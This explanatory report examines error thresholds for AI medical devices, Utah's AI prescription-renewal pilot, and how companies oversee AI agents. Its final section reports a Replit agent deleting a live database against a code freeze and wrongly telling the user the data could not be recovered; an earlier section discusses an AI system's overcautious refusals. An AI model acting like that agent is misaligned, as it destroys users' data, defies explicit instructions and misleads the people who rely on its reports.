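A regulator who wants to know how well the software detects disease needs the 13% figure. A patient who has just been cleared cares about the 4% figure, which is the chance that they have the disease anyway. The manufacturer could advertise the 3% figure because it is the lowest.

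The last two rates also depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. Among the 500 participants whom IDx recruited in the ordinary way, only 19% had the disease. In a population with a prevalence of 12.3%, the same software would miss about 16 of every 1,000 people tested, and only 2% of the people it cleared would have the disease. False referrals would rise from a quarter of all referrals to more than 40%.

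### Why the FDA accepted the misses

FDA guidance on such decisions lists benefits, risks and other factors to weigh. For IDx-DR, the agency concluded that earlier detection could save people's sight and that the likely harm from errors was small. A false referral leads to an eye examination that doctors recommend every year anyway. A missed case delays treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings may still catch it. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist may notice what the software missed.

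Repeated tests of the same patient tend to give the same result, which weakens the argument about repeat screening. If the results were independent, two tests in a row would miss only 1.6% of diseased patients. But when IDx had 24 people photographed ten times each, 23 got the same result every time. A lesion outside the camera's view this year will probably be outside it next year too. A second screening helps mainly because the disease may have become more obvious by then.

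The software flagged every participant above the lowest grade of retinopathy that counted as disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. All its misses were therefore in that lowest grade, which the sensitivity figure doesn't show. However, 16 successes out of 16 are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17% for the most advanced form.

The argument about eye specialists has a different problem, which is that the FDA was counting on patients to attend appointments that many of them were already missing. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, which is the main reason to put the device in primary care.

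### How the reference standard changes the error rate

IDx later became Digital Diagnostics and adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of that version with 626 participants. The software's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% by one reference standard and 79.6% by another.

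For the first figure, the Wisconsin readers graded the same handheld pictures that the software had analysed. For the second, they graded wide stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans, as in the original trial. The second standard is stricter because it includes disease outside the handheld camera's frame and swelling that a flat picture doesn't show. A company that published only the 97.3% would accurately report how well its software reads a picture but would leave out how often it misses the disease, which patients need to know.

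The expert readers, who were among the most experienced in the world, caught 67.2% of the cases when they had only the handheld pictures, significantly fewer than the software. The software still missed one diseased eye in five. It missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the readers missed the same 14 and nine others. According to the paper, none of the 14 needed immediate treatment.

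The 79.6% had a lower bound of 75.1% and narrowly passed, which suggests that the floor was again 75%, six years after the first approval.

Abràmoff and colleagues defend the handheld version's lower accuracy by calculating how many more patients it would need to reach. It caught 81.5% of cases, compared with 87.2% for the desktop version. The ratio is 1.07, so the handheld version finds more disease overall if clinics use it on at least 7% more patients. This is a good argument for a public health service, but a patient whose clinic could have afforded the desktop version still faces a higher chance of a missed diagnosis.

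### Clearance by equivalence

IDx-DR came to market through De Novo, a route for devices with no precedent. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that the FDA's decision also created a category that later devices could join. Their makers have to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. In practice, this means showing that it has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective.

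The rules for the category set no minimum accuracy. They require a company to measure sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the device under realistic conditions, check how much results vary between users and cameras, and train operators. The numerical limits come from trial protocols and the predicate device's results.

AEYE-DS, AEYE Health's competing system, followed this route in 2022. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* names IDx-DR as the predicate and sets goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, which the lower bounds of the results had to exceed. The summary doesn't explain these goals, but the lower ends of IDx-DR's intervals in the FDA's 2018 summary were 81.9% and 86.9%. If the goals came from those figures, AEYE-DS was held to a standard based on IDx-DR's results, which was stricter than the one IDx-DR had faced.

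The FDA cleared AEYE Health's software for use with either one or two pictures per eye, even though it met both its sensitivity and specificity goals only with one. With two, it caught one more of the 57 diseased patients but wrongly referred 11 more of the 405 healthy ones, and the lower bound for specificity fell to 85.2%, below the goal. The company argued that finding more disease justified some unnecessary referrals.

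In 2024 AEYE Health sought clearance for a handheld camera, this time using its own desktop version as the predicate. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026, reports all three of AEYE's trials. The table compares them with the two trials of IDx's software, using per-patient results and the stricter reference standard.

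| Trial | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Desktop | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| IDx-DR's successor | Handheld | 81.5% (lower bound 76.9) | 82.2% (lower bound 78.4) |
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% (83–97) | 91% (88–94) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) |

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, say that all three trials exceeded the goals of 82% and 87%. This is true of the best estimates, but the lower bounds for sensitivity in the handheld trials were 79% and 80%, so neither trial would have passed the test that the company applied to its desktop version. The FDA (2024) cleared the handheld version anyway, and the decision's summary of the clinical results includes no numerical goal.

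AEYE-DS may well be the more accurate system, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. AEYE-1 had only 57 participants with the disease, and chance could explain AEYE-DS's lead over IDx-DR on the same model of desktop camera. The confidence intervals for the handheld trials imply about 40 participants with the disease in each. AEYE-2 re-examined 317 people from AEYE-1, so the advertised total of more than 1,200 patients counts them twice.

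Equivalence has a weakness that statisticians call biocreep. If each device may be slightly worse than its predicate, small losses can add up, much as the marginal-risk test for AI models lets total risk grow. Five successors, each three points less sensitive than the last, would lower sensitivity from 87% to 72%. The published results for AEYE-DS don't show such a decline. A fixed minimum would prevent one, but the category still has none. The FDA (2026) cleared another system in the category, iPredict-DR, as substantially equivalent on July 2.

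### Current FDA policy on AI devices

In its more recent decisions, the FDA also tends to specify what a company must measure rather than what score it must reach. In 2025 it authorised software from Clairity that predicts a patient's future risk of disease. The conditions, as reproduced by Innolitics, require "clinically justified measures" of how well the predictions separate people who become ill from those who don't. For an AI system that assesses burns, authorised this year, the FDA wanted evidence that clinicians judge burns better with the software than without it, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. That comparison makes sense for a tool that advises clinicians.

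A trial tests only one version of the software, so updates are a further problem. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and the acceptance criteria it proposes for the new version. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release the listed changes without a new application if they meet those criteria.

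### Criteria that manufacturers set for themselves

Manufacturers also choose their own limits under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which AEYE Health says it follows. A company's senior management must set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company must write criteria based on that policy before it assesses the device. The standard doesn't specify what the criteria should be.

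Suppose one manufacturer accepts a delayed diagnosis in 5% of all patients tested and another accepts it in 0.5%. Both can comply with ISO 14971 if they document their reasoning and follow their own rules. IDx-DR's 3% rate would meet only the first company's criterion. Under the standard, each company states its tolerance in internal documents that auditors and regulators can examine but patients and doctors rarely see.

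European law also requires a manufacturer whose device has met its accuracy target to keep looking for improvements. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them as much as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", the definition doesn't mention cost.

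In the AEYE-DS results, a second picture of each eye found one more case and produced 11 more false referrals. The European regulation doesn't specify how many unnecessary appointments one earlier diagnosis is worth, so it is hard to tell whether a manufacturer would have to require the second picture.

### Borrowed thresholds

Research outside the FDA has also used IDx-DR's minimums. *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras* (Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) tested a Turkish system on 900 patients and set minimums of 85% and 82%, without explaining the choice. The system detected between 90% and 96% of cases, depending on the camera. The reference standard was the opinion of three retina specialists without retinal scans, so these scores aren't comparable with IDx-DR's.

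In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could pick out emergencies among 2,000 text messages from American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For working without a physician, they required at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a benchmark they based on the IDx-DR trial. None of the tools passed, though the language models they tested have since been superseded. The single tool with the best balance between sensitivity and specificity scored about 59% on both.

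The benchmark is hard to justify. The FDA tolerated missed retinopathy because the disease progresses slowly and patients can return the next year. Neither reason applies to a text message about chest pain, or to some drugs in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. About 8% of the messages described a hazard, so a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 16 or 17 hazards per 1,000 messages. One of the arrangements in which clinicians reviewed flagged messages missed only five.

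### Whether accuracy benefits patients

Critics of this approach point out that a correct diagnosis saves a patient's sight only if the patient receives the referral, attends the appointment and gets treatment that works. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for AI screening comes from studies of accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

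Defenders can reply that the reference standard already reflects outcomes, because researchers developed the severity scale by following patients over time. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate in a 2024 paper that an untreated patient whom the software flags has about a 35% chance of moderate or worse vision loss within three years, compared with less than 1.8% for a patient it clears. Doctors also have good evidence that early treatment works, so they don't need to prove it again for each new way of finding the disease.

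A trial that counted cases of blindness would need a very large number of patients. More than 24,000 Americans lose their vision to retinopathy each year, which is fewer than one in 1,000 of the tens of millions with diabetes. Even among 10,000 unscreened patients, there would probably be fewer than ten cases a year. Medical researchers therefore measure something more common, as car companies do when they report injuries instead of deaths.

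Some randomized trials have tested the steps between diagnosis and treatment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* measured how efficiently clinics worked. In another, the ACCESS trial, AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. But only 16 of the 25 with an abnormal result then saw an eye specialist. If adults followed up at the same rate, a device that caught 87% of cases would get about 56% of diseased patients to a specialist, and raising its sensitivity to 93% would add only four percentage points.

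The number of patients tested matters even more. If half of the 238 diseased patients in the earlier example saw an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases, the ophthalmologist would find 87 of them, while IDx-DR would find about 208 if every patient took the test. So far, few patients take it. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who compete with the manufacturer, say that the first two autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. The FDA can require a company to prove that its device is accurate before selling it, but it can't make clinics buy the device or patients keep their appointments.

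## The Utah dispute over AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state had not set a pass mark for the system like the one IDx agreed with the FDA. Doctronic, the startup that built the system, reported that it matched doctors' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. The state's AI office wanted to know whether the system could help patients who run out of medicine. By late April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend the programme.

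### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline the doctor named on a renewal if that doctor only lends their name and never deals with the patient. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

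A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The system must refer a case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify.

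The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of permitted drugs also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and anything that needs routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the 192 drugs on the original list include metformin, a diabetes drug, and the same memo notes that a patient's kidney results matter when a doctor renews it. The list includes both vitamin E and rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, so one error rate for all renewals would be a poor measure of the harm errors could do.

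### How the doctors step back

For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the signed agreement, the 250 is a count of patients across the whole programme, or about 1.3 patients per drug if each renews only one. Some accounts instead describe it as a count for each of the nine classes of drug, which would have meant 2,250 reviews before the doctors reduced their role.

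By the rule of three, 250 patients without a dangerous renewal would show only that such renewals happen to fewer than about 1.2% of patients. If all 1,250 patients had none, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Sampling is a weak safeguard against anything rarer. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and two of them were dangerous, doctors who checked 10% would find a dangerous one about every five months, and nine others would go unchecked in that time.

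Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the system and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. The agreement doesn't set a score for any of these benchmarks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each reduction in review, and that the office can cancel the pilot if the company misses its safety benchmarks. But without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether it has missed one. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the office hasn't committed to a point at which it would stop the programme.

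Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, appears to be more specific. Clinicians review the first 250 requests in advance, and Legion must also reach a required level, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### What the agreement rates measure

The 99.2% comes from a study that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote, covering 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in all but four cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. At least 91 patients therefore received a different diagnosis and a matching plan. Many minor illnesses have the same treatment, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it suggests that the plans were easy to match. The company's proposal to the state doesn't specify who decided whether two plans aligned.

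The study also covered urgent care rather than renewals. An urgent-care clinician diagnoses someone who has just fallen ill, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed in a patient who may feel fine. This difference was easy to miss in January, when Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches doctors' plans 99% of the time.

The first results from the pilot itself, covering five months, came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these results:

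| System's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor questioned it, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Don't renew | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

Counting the requests it declined, the first doctor agreed with the system about 85% of the time.

The 97% is a generous measure. The second doctors saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the figure could rise above 91% but not fall below it. If the first doctors had objected to 9% of renewals at random, and the second doctors had objected to 9% of those at random, both would have objected to fewer than 1% of renewals and the score would have been over 99%. The second doctors actually upheld about a third of the objections, which suggests that many were about real problems, although a doctor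 who knows that a colleague has doubts may be more inclined to share them.

This makes one of the state's claims harder to interpret. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, but the slides don't give either rate. A fair comparison would need two doctors to separately judge the same random sample of cases, including renewals nobody had questioned.

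None of these percentages measures harm. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor could miss the same dangerous interaction, and the case would count as agreement. A disagreement may also be harmless. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI office noted that the company had graded the disputed cases as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Because a doctor was still approving every renewal, that is reassuring about the system and a doctor working together, but not about the system alone.

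The 87 overcautious refusals also matter because patients may run out of pills while waiting for a doctor. In its slides, the state describes overcaution as good. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would turn some of the 87 refusals into renewals, and probably some of the 193 that doctors had agreed with. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, which doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of 250 patients after an update. By contrast, IDx's software stayed locked throughout its trial.

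### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter recommending that the programme be suspended immediately, pending further discussion. The board didn't mention any of the figures above. It wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the programme only after the system was live.

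The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. They said practising medical specialists had vetted it before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also suggested the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chair, summarized the state's position to the press as "no, you don’t have a say in it" (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

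The state's reply was correct about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what came after it. Events also partly supported the case for consulting the board. The experts who checked the drug list before launch had left in flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The AI office proposed removing it after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public. The office also proposed that patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The slides confirm that the state removed one drug, but they don't name it.

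The state's own authority is also uncertain. Discussing a later pilot, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. If it is a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission. The executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked for it. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

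### A doctor's renewal or none at all

In its May 6 memo, the AI office considered whether the system should have to see a patient's full medical record. It argued that ordinary renewals often don't meet that standard. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

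The comparison is useful but incomplete, as the office admitted. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, while an emergency doctor can examine them. The office also conceded that missing records matter most in the long-term care of chronic disease, which Doctronic's system handles. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or book a free remote appointment, but not refusing those who declined, because a strict rule would exclude many people who have no regular doctor.

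The office also compared the system with a patient getting no renewal. The memo cites an estimate, also used by the company, that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, including the cost of the drugs. Even if all 125,000 deaths were preventable, that share would be 37,500, or about 375 in Utah, which has roughly 1% of the country's population. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since they don't make the drugs cheaper.

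Whether the system reduces harm depends on how many of its users would otherwise have gone without a renewal. Suppose that a doctor's renewals harm 1 patient in 100, the system's renewals harm 2, and going without a renewal harms 5. If 10 of every 100 users would have gone without, the system raises the number harmed from 1.4 to 2. If 40 would have gone without, the system lowers it from 2.6 to 2. The board and the AI office could agree on all three rates and still disagree about the programme because they have different patients in mind.

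In this example, the system breaks even when 25 of every 100 users would otherwise have gone without a renewal. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but people who seek an online renewal aren't a random sample of adults, and some without a regular doctor still find a way to renew. The office acknowledged that it doesn't know who chooses to use the system. It proposed recording why patients decline to share their records, which would at least identify some who have no doctor. Asking all users what they would have done without the system would be more useful.

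Even a correct renewal can lead a patient to miss a useful doctor's visit, which error rates don't measure. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on their other problems. The agreement partly protects these visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

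### Demands for independent evidence

The commentary, published in March, called the safeguards meaningful but criticized the limited pre-launch evidence and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. In its January announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the state had promised to share findings publicly, but the commentary found no plan to publish Doctronic's own results. The state has since published the first results and begun an independent review.

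The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wanted that evidence before the doctors stepped back. In June, it wrote to the board that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself establish that a system is safe to work alone. It wanted to know whether the system misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which would inflate the 91% if the doctors saw the system's answer before giving their own. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had already backed the board's call for suspension.

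The College opposed autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed them to be safe and effective, so a good enough study might change its position. It didn't say how low the error rate would have to be, and neither did the board, the AI office or the company in their public exchanges. They have disagreed about what the system should be compared with, how good the evidence is and who gets to decide, so a better estimate of the error rate would settle only part of the dispute.

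### Who pays for a mistake

Doctors are normally responsible for the prescriptions they sign. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office objected in May that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the improvements to the programme.

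Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The policy protects patients less than it may seem to, because malpractice insurance generally pays only what the insured party legally owes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor on the state's advisory group, told Marketplace that courts haven't yet settled whether a company behind such a system is responsible as a doctor would be.

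### Since the summer

Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. When Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot about seven months in, doctors were still approving every renewal. By then, the AI office had set up a joint working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Both accounts may have been accurate at different times, because the AI office can amend the plan in writing. If each patient made one request, a 10% check would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

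The state does not appear to have published the findings of its independent review. The agreement's 12 months ended in late October, and the state does not seem to have announced whether it granted the single extension the terms allow.

Utah has meanwhile expanded the wider programme. In early October it announced three more pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

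One of the new pilots, Nolla Health's, goes further than Doctronic's because its app can write a first prescription, for creams and other topical acne treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after the app has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. Nolla worked with the medical board before launch. The measure Nolla reports is again agreement with clinicians, at more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

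A hundred patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 3% of patients. Doctronic's 250 patients would provide stronger evidence, but the acne pilot excludes severe cases and drugs taken by mouth, so a mistake is likely to do much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

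## What companies tolerate from AI agents in practice

Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before its system could renew a prescription, and the state wrote down which renewals doctors would check. A company that lets an AI agent send its invoices or change its code usually doesn't need anyone's permission, and it has little reason to publish how many mistakes it will accept. Its tolerance is usually implicit. The main clues are which tasks the company delegates, how many steps an agent may take before a person checks its work, what the agent can change, and which failures lead the company to restrict it.

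SaaStr, which runs events for the software industry, has three staff and more than 20 agents. In *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte*, its founder, Jason Lemkin, says that an agent draws up lists of people to email, but a person has to press "publish" because the database holds 450,000 names. SaaStr lets an agent write sales contracts, send them for signature and bill the customer without anyone approving each step. This suggests that SaaStr worries more about a bad mailing than a bad invoice, but it doesn't show what error rate the company would accept for either.

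### How much freedom deployed agents have

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of such habits. It is also the source of the step counts that Wang and colleagues cite. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

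| Practice | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| Another AI model checks outputs | 52% | 31 |
| The team has no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 |

Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as systems that depend mainly on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that people do some of the checking. With only 31 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, allowing for sampling error alone.

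Reliability was the main obstacle to building these systems. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The teams deployed unreliable agents by limiting the damage they could do. One agent investigates faults in a live system and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything. Others make changes in an isolated copy, which must pass automatic checks before anyone uses the result. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Many teams also released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were available to catch them.

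These restrictions suggest a low tolerance for errors that reach customers or live systems, but they don't show how many errors the companies accept before a person checks the work. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right makes at least one error in about 10% of ten-step runs, compared with about 40% for an agent that gets 95% right. Two companies with the same ten-step rule could therefore give their reviewers very different amounts of bad work.

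According to the interviews, teams kept runs short partly out of caution, but also because the problems were complex, the agents planned unpredictably and long runs took time. So some teams might allow 50 steps with a better model.

The sample probably makes companies look more careful than they are. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The respondents had built the agents, so they had some reason to describe those agents as well controlled. The survey is also more than a year old, and models can now work alone for much longer. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

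### What usage records add

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, uses records of what people did rather than their recollections. It covers sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by customers' agents.

By default, Claude Code at the time asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's request and the agent stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

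That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found they couldn't trust the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

A company can give an agent more freedom without tolerating more errors. Suppose an agent makes ten serious errors in every 1,000 actions, and a person checks 80% of the actions and catches every error among them, so two errors get through. If a better model makes five errors, the person can check 60% of the actions and still let two through. Something like this may have happened inside Anthropic between August and December 2025, when Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

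Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by its customers' agents, and that 0.8% of calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. However, those customers may also review their agents' work later, outside the records Anthropic can see. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, although some may have occurred in tests.

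Sampling by action also gives most weight to the busiest agents. An agent that edits a file 1,000 times gets 1,000 times the weight of one that makes a single bank transfer. A reversible action can still be expensive. If a shop's agent sets a price a hundred times too low, the shop can correct it, but customers may already have placed orders.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is more likely because nobody can sensibly approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps, a reason Anthropic also gives, than because companies accept more risk on harder jobs.

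### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action may be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only five commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all commands. To find out how carefully people review commands, an organization has to plant a dangerous one and see who notices it.

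Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed one ordinary permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If one command in 500 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they still approve a dangerous command about once in every 580 commands. A company with such reviewers would have a rule that seems to tolerate no dangerous commands, but its error rate would be almost the same as if it had no reviewers.

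The testers in Anthropic's study had less reason to be careful than most developers, since they weren't working on their own projects. But that alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, because they had no more at stake at the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop. However, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people using the coding tool Cursor also stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

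People object when a question seems worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste, but they show that users were reading the plans. A company may therefore exercise more control by requiring approval for one plan than for a hundred commands.

The choice of comparison matters as much for agents as it does for cars. Anthropic wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable for an early version of its automatic check "depends on what you're comparing against". According to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, staff have since compared the risk with that of "the average human reviewer". The average reviewer, like the average driver, is easier to beat than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes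 changes to live systems themselves.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Failures let outsiders compare what a company says about errors with what it does. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent also told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he was able to recover it.

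Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Taken literally, that means zero tolerance for such errors. But Replit had used one database for both testing and live data and given the agent access to it, so little besides the user's instructions prevented a deletion.

Replit's response was closer to its stated policy. Within 72 hours, Masad announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring lost data, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database. Separating the databases protects users better than a promise to make the agent more obedient, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. But SaaStr complained that users still couldn't enforce a freeze on code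 changes.

After Replit deleted his company's database, Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". He then used Replit to build more than ten applications, which people have used over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr. His company evidently could tolerate one deleted database, at least when it got the data back and Replit fixed the cause.

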